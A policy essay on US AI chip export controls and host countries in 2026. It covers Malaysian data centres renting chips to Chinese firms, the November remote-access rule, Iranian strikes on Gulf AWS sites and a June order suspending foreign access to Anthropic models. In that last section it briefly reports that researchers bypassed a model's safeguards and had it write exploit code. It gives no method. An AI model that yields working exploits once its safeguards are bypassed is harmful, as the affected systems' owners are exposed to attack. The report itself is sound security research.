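In July 2025, under US pressure, Malaysia introduced a rule that anyone exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country must get a permit and notify the authorities 30 days in advance. Importing the chips still requires no licence. The government therefore never built a register of which company held which chips. When it wanted to know in November 2026 whether any had left the country, the trade ministry had to check customs records.

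The permit rule did not touch chips that stayed in Malaysia, whoever was using them.

### ByteDance's 36,000 rented chips

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had arranged to use about 36,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips operated in Malaysia by a company called Aolani. The equipment would cost about $2.5 billion, more than six times the value of the servers in the Singapore fraud case.

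A group of 36,000 chips would fill 500 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks and draw about 65 megawatts, not counting cooling. If ByteDance used all of them together at 40% of their rated speed, it could train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the diffusion rule's threshold for frontier models, in about a month.

ByteDance would have needed a licence to buy the chips itself. The 2023 rules apply to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, and BIS repeated this in guidance on 31 May 2026. A ByteDance subsidiary in Johor therefore counts as a Chinese buyer, even if its directors are Malaysian. Aolani could buy the same chips freely as long as its ultimate parent was not Chinese.

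Aolani could also rent them out. American export law covers goods, software and technology that move from one place or person to another, and a customer who logs in from Beijing receives none of these. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a cloud is not subject to its rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The opinion predates the modern AI industry, and few people then expected that a company could rent enough computing to build something its government was not allowed to import.

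The arrangement broke no rule that BIS was enforcing. In May 2025 BIS had warned that an exporter might need a licence if it knew that its chips would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in a country such as China, but an exporter would rarely know this about a company that runs video apps. The diffusion rule formally required a licence for Aolani's chips, which came to nearly twice what the rule would have let all of Malaysia import under ordinary licences. But BIS did not enforce that rule, and repealed it in November 2026.

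BIS has since taken a harder line, in its November rule, on the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese remote customers. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions on this "significant but contestable", and operators that relied on the 2009 opinion may have to dispute them.

The May guidance left renting as the main lawful way for a Chinese company to use the newest Nvidia chips. Renting suited Washington better than a sale in some respects, because Aolani kept the machines and could have closed ByteDance's account if the law changed.

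### What the November 2026 rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the change on 15 November, and the rule took effect on 19 November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI, under an executive order. The announcement stated, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, although BIS will have to administer it.

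One part concerns the customers of data centres anywhere in the world. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips, or servers that contain them, if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and the other countries in group D:5, such as Russia. In American export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot protect itself by not asking.

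BIS set the threshold at 12 million TPP, its measure of processing performance:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 GB200s

Three hundred GB200 chips fill just over four racks. ByteDance's reported 36,000 chips come to about 1.44 billion TPP, or 120 times the threshold. A customer with 300 chips would need more than ten years to train a model that ByteDance could train in a month.

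An operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a cluster between two buildings, because BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one. It is less clear how far the rule limits the use of finished models. Many models run well on a few dozen chips, and copies in different places do not need to be connected. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers may train their models in China and run them abroad.

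The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, because BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat. This exemption is important for ByteDance, whose main product is a recommender system. The same chips can rank videos and later train a language model, so an operator would have to check what its customer runs as well as who the customer is.

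The other part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. But companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment.

| Who buys new chips for a site in Malaysia | Licence that BIS enforced before 19 November 2026 | Licence now |
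|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company with no Chinese customers | No | Yes |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian company that rents large amounts of computing to a Chinese company | No | Yes |
| American company with no Chinese customers | No | No, but the exporter must report the shipment |
| American company that rents large amounts of computing to a Chinese company | No | Yes, except for recommender systems |

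Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or, in BIS's words, "face future export restrictions". Some shipments already in transit when the rule took effect can arrive until 21 December 2026.

BIS will consider applications to serve Chinese customers case by case. A Chinese company that wants to own chips outside China still faces a presumption of refusal, so it now has a better chance of renting in Johor than of buying there. The policy is reasonable if the aim is to keep some control, but it does not ban rentals. How much computing power Chinese companies can rent will depend on BIS's future decisions, and probably on relations with Beijing at the time.

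Nvidia had already required its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese, according to Downing (2026) in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The Chinese share of business in Malaysia as a whole was already close to this cap, but the cap would rule out a partner that built a cluster for one Chinese tenant. After BIS released its rule, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to Morales (2026) in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

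Limits on renting may increase smuggling. Downing reported that the black market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million by early November, as Chinese buyers ran short of legal alternatives. A company that can no longer rent in Johor will be willing to pay more for chips smuggled into China, and higher prices attract more smugglers. The new licence requirement for Malaysia should make it harder for smugglers to get chips there, but only if BIS or someone else checks where the licensed chips are.

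### Speedmatrix, YTL and Alibaba

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. American and Singaporean authorities were examining whether it had diverted chips to China.

The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese internet company Alibaba, according to *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). The chips were in a Johor data centre owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate and one of Nvidia's cloud partners.

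Even if this report is correct, it does not show that anyone broke the law, because that depends on who owns Megaspeed. If Megaspeed is a Singaporean company, Speedmatrix did for Alibaba what Aolani did for ByteDance, and it needed no licence before 19 November. If a Chinese company ultimately owns Megaspeed, Speedmatrix should have had a licence before it received the chips. The evidence of ownership is in company records in Singapore and China, and an inspector could not determine it from the servers in the Johor data hall.

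On 23 November, BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not say in the notice that diversion had occurred. BIS listed "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed's companies in Singapore and Thailand. 7Road is a Chinese games company from which Megaspeed reportedly split off in 2023. Megaspeed said that it took American export law extremely seriously and welcomed government scrutiny.

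BIS will probably refuse any application to supply the listed companies. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that the investigations in Singapore and the United States continue. A government that controls the supply can act on suspicion alone, which is quicker than proving a case in court. But acting on suspicion gives the host's officials no evidence they could use themselves.

### Malaysia's change of position in two weeks

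Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, at first saw no reason to investigate Speedmatrix, saying on 10 November that there was no credible evidence against the company and no formal request from a foreign government. Two days later he said that if it had bought chips for its own use in data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". Reuters reported this in *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

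Johari was probably right about the law. The permit rule covers exports, and nobody had shown that Speedmatrix exported anything. He also said that restricted chips must be for domestic use. He seems to have thought that a chip in Johor that Alibaba used met that test, whereas American officials considered it in effect a Chinese chip.

The ministry soon became more cautious. On 13 November it said that it had not cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and that its visits to data centres were routine monitoring. On 18 November Johari told operators to comply with the new American restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 24 November the ministry announced that Malaysia's investment agency would advise every data centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve the seven listed companies.

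This advice went further than American law required. The Entity List restricts the supply of goods, software and technology, and a landlord who provides floor space and electricity may supply none of these. The advice was also a notable step because Malaysia has long said it recognises only United Nations sanctions, though the government avoided formally breaking with that position by not issuing an order. By 3 December one of the region's largest operators, DayOne, had stopped dealing with Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). DayOne began as the overseas arm of a Chinese data centre company, GDS, but it too has customers who need American chips.

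Evicting a tenant is not always the safest way to deal with suspect chips. An inspector can count Speedmatrix's servers while they are in a known building, but once the landlord asks for them to be removed, someone has to track them to their next location.

The two governments disagreed about which companies were Malaysian. BIS listed three of the seven under Malaysia, but the ministry replied that one of them, PT Megaspeed International, had no operations in the country. Tan describes it as an Indonesian subsidiary. Singapore's authorities complained that they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts during their own investigation in 2025. Washington can hardly expect a host government to act against a company unless it shares its suspicions with that government.

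Johari also proposed a law to monitor data centres. Companies that plan to build one would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of AI chips they bring in. That would give Malaysia the register it lacks and help it notice missing chips. But he did not list customers among the required disclosures, so such a register would have recorded Aolani's 36,000 chips correctly without naming ByteDance as the customer.

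### What the banks did

Lenders reacted faster than the government. Bankers told Teoh that by 13 November, before BIS published its rule, banks had put on hold about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres. The bankers expected delays of up to six months, and one said that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you". YTL Power, which owns YTL's data centre business, lost an eighth of its market value within a week.

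Some investment stayed in Malaysia, but a property consultant told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective, and that projects that depend on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply could struggle to find funding. Someone who had managed a Malaysian data centre project said that up to half the capacity companies had signed for across Southeast Asia might never exist. The same person suggested that operators may have signed electricity contracts ahead of demand to lock in the price, with half the capacity meant for Chinese clients. By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion in cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule.

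Even before the rule, the industry faced questions about financing and returns, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026), so American policy does not explain every stalled project.

The banks' caution gives Washington influence over companies that never apply for a licence. This influence is crude, because a bank does not want to investigate whether a borrower's tenants are lawful and may refuse careful Malaysian operators along with careless ones. American companies can reassure lenders more easily because they can import chips without a licence, so they will probably take over some of the space that Chinese customers leave. This would improve American control of the chips in Johor, but some Malaysian companies would lose business.

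Huawei could also supply chips to those companies, but not at the same scale. On paper, it would take more than 200,000 of Huawei's newest Ascend chips to match the computing power of ByteDance's 36,000 Blackwells, which is over a tenth of all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026.

### A host that had promised nothing

Malaysia did not deceive the United States about Chinese customers. It had no agreement like G42's, and its operators rented out chips under a legal opinion that BIS had written. For most of this period, there was no American rule on renting for Malaysia to enforce, though some American officials may see it as an unreliable host.

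Malaysia's record on diversion is more mixed. It introduced the permit requirement within months of the Singapore charges, but more than a year later it still had no good way to tell how many chips should be in the country. A shortage of inspectors may be part of the reason. Washington was short of them too, since BIS reportedly had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia in 2025. The ministry probably also had little interest in asking who the data centres' customers were, because it wanted to attract investors and data centres brought in more than a third of Malaysia's approved investment.

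Each of these weaknesses needs a different response. Malaysia's government became interested within two weeks, once the supply of chips and the banks' money were at risk. A law will take longer because Parliament has to pass it, and training inspectors will take longer still. American threats can get the government interested sooner but can do little to speed up the law or the training. BIS, which has threatened to punish countries that tolerate evasion, could mistake Malaysia's slowness for tolerance.

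The November rule gets around part of this problem by placing the duty on companies. An operator in Johor must now find out who ultimately owns its customers, whether or not Malaysian law requires it. The rule works less well for a small company set up to serve a single hidden customer than for a large one with American suppliers and a reputation to protect. To catch such a small company, BIS needs someone in Malaysia who can demand its ownership records and customer list, and only the Malaysian government can give an official that power. If the proposed law covers customers as well as chips, that will be fairly good evidence that Malaysia was willing to police customers but lacked the means.

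## The Iran war and the attacks on Gulf data centres

In March 2026, Iranian drones put Amazon data centres out of service in the UAE and Bahrain, both close partners of the United States. Six months later, Amazon had still not fully restored them. This risk of physical attack differs from American officials' worry about Malaysia, which was that it did not know who was using its chips.

### From the first strikes to December 2026

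The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with missiles and drones against the Gulf states. On the afternoon of 1 March, objects struck a UAE data centre belonging to Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). This caused "sparks and fire", according to an AWS notice quoted by 404 Media, and firefighters cut the power. The next day AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the UAE and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). Water from the firefighting added to the damage. Banks, businesses and government bodies lost services, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026).

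AWS divides each region into several availability zones, separate data centres that back each other up. This protects customers from a fire or power cut in one building. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the system failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. AWS advised customers to move to other regions. According to Responsible Statecraft, however, Gulf governments could not legally move their most sensitive data because their own laws required them to keep it in the country.

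Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) then released a video threatening the Stargate campus near Abu Dhabi. Iran also published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel, including sites belonging to Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Oracle, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*.

In mid-June the United States and Iran agreed to stop fighting and negotiate for 60 days, but in July President Trump declared the ceasefire "over" and American strikes resumed. On 21 July the IRGC said that its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain. In *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026) could not verify the claim. Just Security wrote that the missiles had hit Amazon's data centres. But Bahrain said it had intercepted the attack, and AWS had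 not confirmed any damage, according to International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026). The AWS status page showed no change, but this is weak evidence against new damage because the Bahrain region had been disrupted since March.

On 15 September AWS told customers that it could not recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). Most customers had resumed work elsewhere using backups or data they could still reach. AWS said it was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for restoring service. The war had not ended by 5 December, when AP's *Leaders at Doha Forum voice frustration* (2026) reported that Qatar's prime minister said the mediators sometimes reached a stalemate.

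### A loyal host can still be a dangerous place

Before the war, officials who discussed the security of foreign data centres mostly worried about intruders and unlawful users. Jared Mondschein, a RAND researcher formerly at the State Department, said that the discussions he attended "rarely revolved around kinetic risks", meaning physical attack (Combs (2026), in *Tech and AI sovereignty in focus*). Customer checks and server counts don't protect a data centre from drones. Mondschein said that the United States would also struggle to defend privately owned data centres at home.

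By 6 May, Gulf air defences had stopped about 93% of the ballistic missiles and 95% of the drones that Iran had fired, according to *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026). In total, 150 of 2,201 missiles and 253 of 5,208 drones had got through. Soliman concludes from the interception rates that defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible".

The rates are less reassuring for a single large building that an enemy can attack repeatedly. If each drone has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 does so is

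1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%

This assumes that every drone has the same chance of getting through, and a site with its own air defences should do better than the national average. But one hit can be very expensive, since Epoch AI estimates the first two buildings at the Abu Dhabi campus at $7.6 billion, or $3.8 billion each. The UAE plans to spread later phases over smaller sites, which would reduce the loss from any single strike. It is also considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

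The tie to the United States also influenced what Iran attacked. The IRGC said it had hit Amazon because the company supported the American military. CSIS writes that the AWS infrastructure serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for American operations, and that Washington had not meaningfully consulted Gulf governments about this. If so, these governments were hosting part of the American war effort without agreeing to it.

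Responsible Statecraft points out that Iran did not target Chinese data centres in the Gulf. It argues that Gulf states gave up a useful form of insurance when they excluded Chinese companies at Washington's request. A ministry with a backup at Huawei might have kept working in March, but a backup with an American company in Europe would have served the same purpose if national law had allowed it. Iran also struck energy sites and other civilian infrastructure, so it would probably have attacked the UAE even if there had been no American data centres there.

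### Did the data centres bring American protection?

Some people in the Gulf had hoped for the opposite effect. Three days before the war, Semafor reported that Gulf states were betting that Washington would support their security if they became critical partners of companies like Google and OpenAI. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations called AI "the mother of all insurance policies". Semafor noted that the idea was untested.

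American data centres did not deter an attack and were among Iran's first targets. Iran threatened the Stargate campus but is not known to have hit it, possibly because it feared the American response. Other explanations are at least as likely, such as successful air defence or the fact that hitting an unfinished building would do little to disrupt services.

It is harder to tell whether data centres make the United States more willing to defend a host. The United States was already fighting Iran when the drones hit Amazon's data centres, so its response cannot show whether such an attack would bring it into a war. When American strikes resumed in July, the US military said it wanted to weaken Iran's ability to attack commercial shipping. It may also have wanted to protect Amazon's buildings, but it did not give that as the reason.

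The decision to start the war is more revealing, because a host with real influence over Washington should at least have had a say in it. But Reuters' *Iran survives ‘Epic Fury,’ leaving Gulf states exposed and questioning US protection* (2026) described the Gulf states as spectators to decisions that changed their security, and Gulf sources said that their confidence in American protection had fallen. Trillion-dollar investment promises and plans for the largest AI campus outside the United States had not given them a say. Saudi Arabia and Qatar signed a defence pact with each other in early December 2026, according to *Middle East conflict* by Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues. The pact suggests that they do not want to depend on Washington alone.

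Good backups also weaken the case for protecting Gulf data centres. Amazon could move most of its Gulf customers to other regions, and it plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, so the damaged sites matter more to the UAE and Bahrain than to Amazon. A five-gigawatt campus with no substitute would give the United States a stronger reason to defend Abu Dhabi, but it would also be a better target for Iran. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* warns that the United States makes itself dependent on infrastructure that regional enemies can reach. Washington can reduce this risk by keeping spare capacity elsewhere, but the UAE then has less reason to expect US help.

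### What the war adds to the cost

The cost estimate in Just Security comes from a model in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) that compares a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries over 12 years. In the model, an American site is worth about $10 billion over its life. Before the war, a site in the UAE was worth 3.5% more, partly because it could open in about 22 months instead of 24.

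A delay of a couple of months matters because a fully running site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month. A late site earns that income later, when it is worth less in today's money, and an American site loses about $550 million in value for each year of delay. By comparison, doubling the price of electricity would cost it $441 million.

Just Security cites the assumptions for a short war: a six-month delay, 10% higher non-IT construction costs and yearly insurance at 0.5% of capital cost. For a long war, the researchers doubled all three. A hand calculation roughly reproduces their results. Epoch AI's figure for Abu Dhabi implies a capital cost of $3.8 billion for 100 megawatts, of which about a fifth, or $760 million, is for everything except IT equipment. Insurance at 0.5% of the full capital cost is $19 million a year, which has a present value of about $160 million over 12 years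 at the model's 6% discount rate.

| Added cost for a UAE site ($ million) | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of 6 or 12 months | 275 | 550 |
| Non-IT construction costs up 10% or 20% | 76 | 152 |
| War insurance at 0.5% or 1% a year | 160 | 320 |
| Total | 511 | 1,022 |
| Total as a share of $10 billion | 5% | 10% |
| Change in the published model (percentage points) | 5.2 | 11.3 |

In the published model, the UAE falls from 3.5% ahead of the United States to 1.7% behind after a short war and 7.8% behind after a long one. The hand calculation ignores taxes and uses the American cost of delay, so its close match for a short war is partly luck, but the calculation does show that delay is the largest item. The UAE's main advantage was speed, which the war has put at risk.

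The researchers call their wartime estimates highly uncertain, and the evidence since June is mixed. The war has lasted nine months, which makes the long-war case more relevant. But the first phase of Stargate UAE seems to be only about three months late, although much of the work predates the fighting.

The model's most optimistic assumption may be the price of insurance. The researchers cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the war began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. If that buys one year of cover, the rate is 5%, ten times the 0.5% the model assumes for a short war. An owner who insured the whole $3.8 billion at that rate would pay $190 million a year, or about $1.6 billion in today's money over 12 years. Prices should fall after the first shock, and an owner could choose to insure only part of the site. But the model's 0.5% is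 only about twice the pre-war price.

Higher demand could offset much of this. In the model, a 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to a site's value, which would more than cover the cost of a short war. A company with no spare capacity in Texas may therefore still build in Abu Dhabi.

### Soliman's case that the Gulf's course has not changed

Soliman argues that Iran attacked the data centres to frighten investors but failed because the Gulf still has capital, energy and a good location. State funds there will pay $30 billion to $50 billion for a gigawatt of compute and can wait decades for a return. He compares the Gulf with Taiwan, which built the world's leading chip industry under the threat of a Chinese invasion. The comparison is imperfect because China has never bombed Taiwan's factories.

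Soliman's strongest argument is about capital, and the cost model largely does not address it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a large technology company pays for the site from its own cash and wants a normal return. Soliman writes that under many Gulf agreements the host puts up the money, which greatly reduces the American company's risk. A government that wants an AI industry for its own sake may accept a return several percent lower. But it cannot make an American company send engineers or customers there.

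Energy is a weaker reason to build in the Gulf. The research organisation GovAI, in *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, estimated that a 100-megawatt site costs about the same in the UAE and the United States, and that energy is cheaper in the United States. The Gulf's main attraction was that its governments could get a site connected quickly.

Soliman calculates that a signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 milliseconds from the American east coast. The difference would matter for live translation or robots. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reply that such delays do not yet matter for most uses of AI, but may later.

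Investors have reacted in different ways. Brookfield, a large asset manager, confirmed a $20 billion data centre partnership in Qatar, while the developer Pure Data Center Group paused its investment decisions in the Middle East, according to The Next Web. In September, Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues reported in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that the richest Gulf states were still pressing ahead. The UAE also has sites beyond Iran's reach. The Emirati company G42 has built four times as much computing capacity in the United States as at home, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown*.

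So far Soliman has been right about the governments, which have kept building. It is too early to tell whether he is right about the American companies. Most of them had said little about their plans when he wrote in May. They had signed many of their commitments before the war, so their next contracts will be better evidence.

### Does help against Iran predict conduct towards China?

The UAE supported the United States while under Iranian fire, and BIS cited that support when it gave the country easier access to chips in July. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that being a great partner on Iran does not show that the UAE can keep a data centre secure, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*. Success in shooting down drones is also not evidence that a country can find out who owns a shell company.

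The UAE's support against Iran is also limited evidence of what it would be willing to do about China. Iran was attacking Emirati territory, so helping Washington was partly self-defence. In a dispute with China, perhaps over Taiwan, Washington might ask the UAE to shut out Chinese customers and restrict Chinese companies at its ports. The UAE would not be under attack from China, and it would lose business by agreeing.

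A host's conduct is good evidence of its loyalty only if a less loyal state would probably have acted differently. Suppose officials think a host is equally likely to be firm or lenient with Chinese customers. If 95% of firm hosts and 85% of lenient ones would help against Iran if it attacked them, seeing the host help should raise the officials' estimate that it is firm only from 50% to 53%. If 80% of firm hosts but only 30% of lenient ones would close a profitable Chinese tenant's account, seeing the host do so should raise the estimate from 50% to 73%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a small sacrifice over China can be better evidence of loyalty than a large one over Iran.

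The UAE had other options, however. Iran attacked other Gulf states too, and Gulf sources told Reuters in June that the region was moving towards accommodation with Tehran. Emirati leaders backed the American campaign and halted trade with Iran, which showed that they will accept economic losses and physical danger to stay close to Washington, at least when the opponent is a state they already fear.

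The war could also change how the UAE deals with China. If the UAE needs more American interceptors and intelligence, Washington has more to withhold in a dispute about Chinese customers. But if the UAE's leaders conclude that American protection is unreliable, good relations with Beijing become more valuable to them. Both effects may be occurring, and the UAE's support in the war does not show which is stronger.

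In May the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, said of American technology that "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying". Yet *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that the UAE has accepted American conditions on G42 while investing in the French AI company Mistral and experimenting with models derived from Alibaba's. Neither activity gives China access to American chips, but both suggest that Emirati leaders want alternatives to American AI even while they fight on the American side.

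## How far hosts can rely on the United States

In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador said his country was not hedging on American technology. A month later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners everywhere from using its two most advanced AI models. The order lasted 18 days and did not shut down any AI chips, but it showed host governments that the United States could cut off friendly countries' access to an American model overnight. A host that expects this to happen again has a reason to keep Chinese or European alternatives, even if it has no sympathy for China.

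### The June 2026 order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a Commerce Department letter that arrived on the evening of 12 June ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

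The dispute began when Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that they had the model identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited in the letter the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models.

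Lutnick used a type of letter that immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to treat access to a model over a network as an export. This contradicted BIS's old opinions on cloud computing, and a bill to give BIS this power was still before Congress. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. The legal question still matters because Lutnick did not rely on the diffusion rule's control on model weights, so the repeal of that control in November did not remove the power he had used.

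The order also affected models that ran in other companies' data centres. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that customers of the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic, not the platforms. The location of the chips made no difference, so a ministry in Abu Dhabi that used Fable 5 through Microsoft would have lost it even if the servers were in the same city.

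On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. These were more than 100 American companies and government agencies, along with their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a stricter safety filter. Anthropic also promised the US government early access to its most capable future models. Allied governments had no formal part in the settlement between Anthropic and the US government that restored their access to Fable 5.

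### How allied governments responded

The licence requirement was the same for a user in London as for one in Moscow. Three days after the letter, the G7 leaders met in Evian, France. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said beforehand that nobody had done anything wrong, but that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this", according to Fortune (2026). He wanted Canada to build more of its own AI and use more suppliers. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. *Dependence Day?*, a paper on the website of France's AI and digital council (Conseil de l'IA et du numérique), linked the order to the containment strategy behind American chip controls.

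Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that officials at the summit discussed exempting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. Macron also raised European access with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The leaders promised closer cooperation on AI, but the exemption was still under discussion when they left. The first exemptions came nine days later and went to American organisations.

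Allies still have access to Mythos 5 only at Washington's discretion. At the start of July, Anthropic planned to extend access to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, but the Commerce Department kept the power to cut them off, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). OpenAI has also been affected, and released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of government-approved partners. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes the government's new pre-release review of models as voluntary in name but backed by the threat of export controls.

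Chinese ties have already affected one ally's access. Semafor reported that American officials were worried about a Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. South Korea is a treaty ally, and the Biden administration had put it in the top tier of its diffusion rule.

Washington asked allied governments for nothing in June, so the order was not an attempt to pressure them. That may make it more worrying for a host, because a government can avoid punishment by doing what the supplier wants but can do little about a dispute between Washington and an American company.

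### What Washington can do once the chips are installed

A host that already has its chips still depends on American companies for several other things. The US government, or a company acting on its own, could withhold any of them.

| Measure | Effect on a host with working chips | Known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing new chips | Little at first, but the cluster falls behind within a few years | G42 waited nearly two years for Blackwells after agreeing to drop Huawei |
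| Refusing controlled parts | Fewer working servers as machines fail | Megaspeed, under the Entity List since November 2026 |
| Refusing controlled software updates | Unrepaired security flaws, and trouble running newer models | Megaspeed, under the same listing |
| Withdrawing a model or cloud service | Immediate loss of the service | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026; Microsoft customers in India and Israel in 2025 |
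| Demanding data from an American operator | Possibly none that the host notices | Emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland |

The cases involving parts and updates concern a single suspect company. The fear that Washington could similarly cut off a whole friendly state rests on its legal powers. Those powers cover the operation of data centres as well as exports, because American export law forbids anyone to use or service goods they know were exported illegally. In May 2026 BIS told data centre operators that they could keep using and servicing certain chips supplied contrary to its guidance "until further notice", according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. BIS thus claimed the right to decide whether a foreign company may run servers it has already bought.

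American companies have also cut off customers in countries friendly to the United States without an order from Washington. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of European Union sanctions. It restored them about a week later, after Nayara sued. That September it disabled some services for an Israeli military unit after reports that the unit had stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

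In 2013, American prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft fought them in court. Congress settled the dispute in the prosecutors' favour in 2018 with the CLOUD Act. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* points out that the questions people put to an AI system can be as revealing as stored files. A national oil company's questions might show how much it expects to produce, and a ministry's might show which crises it is preparing for. Storing records of these questions at home does not protect them from American demands if an American company runs the service. No Gulf state has publicly named this as a concern, and outsiders could not easily tell if Washington had made such a demand.

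### How hosts protect themselves

The UAE has spread its investments across several countries. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in Stargate and Mistral, and the UAE has committed between $35 billion and $59 billion to data centres in France. In May 2025 MGX announced a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris with Mistral, Nvidia and the French state investment bank. If Washington withdrew American models again, a campus like this could run Mistral's instead. But Nvidia is one of the partners, so the UAE would still depend on American chips.

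Open models give a host more protection from another American order like the one in June, because the host can keep a copy of the weights. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, with G42 and Cerebras, built the reasoning model K2 Think on Alibaba's open Qwen model. The June order would not have stopped an Emirati ministry from running K2 Think on chips in Abu Dhabi. Hosting American chips therefore makes a country less dependent on American models, at least until the chips wear out or become too slow.

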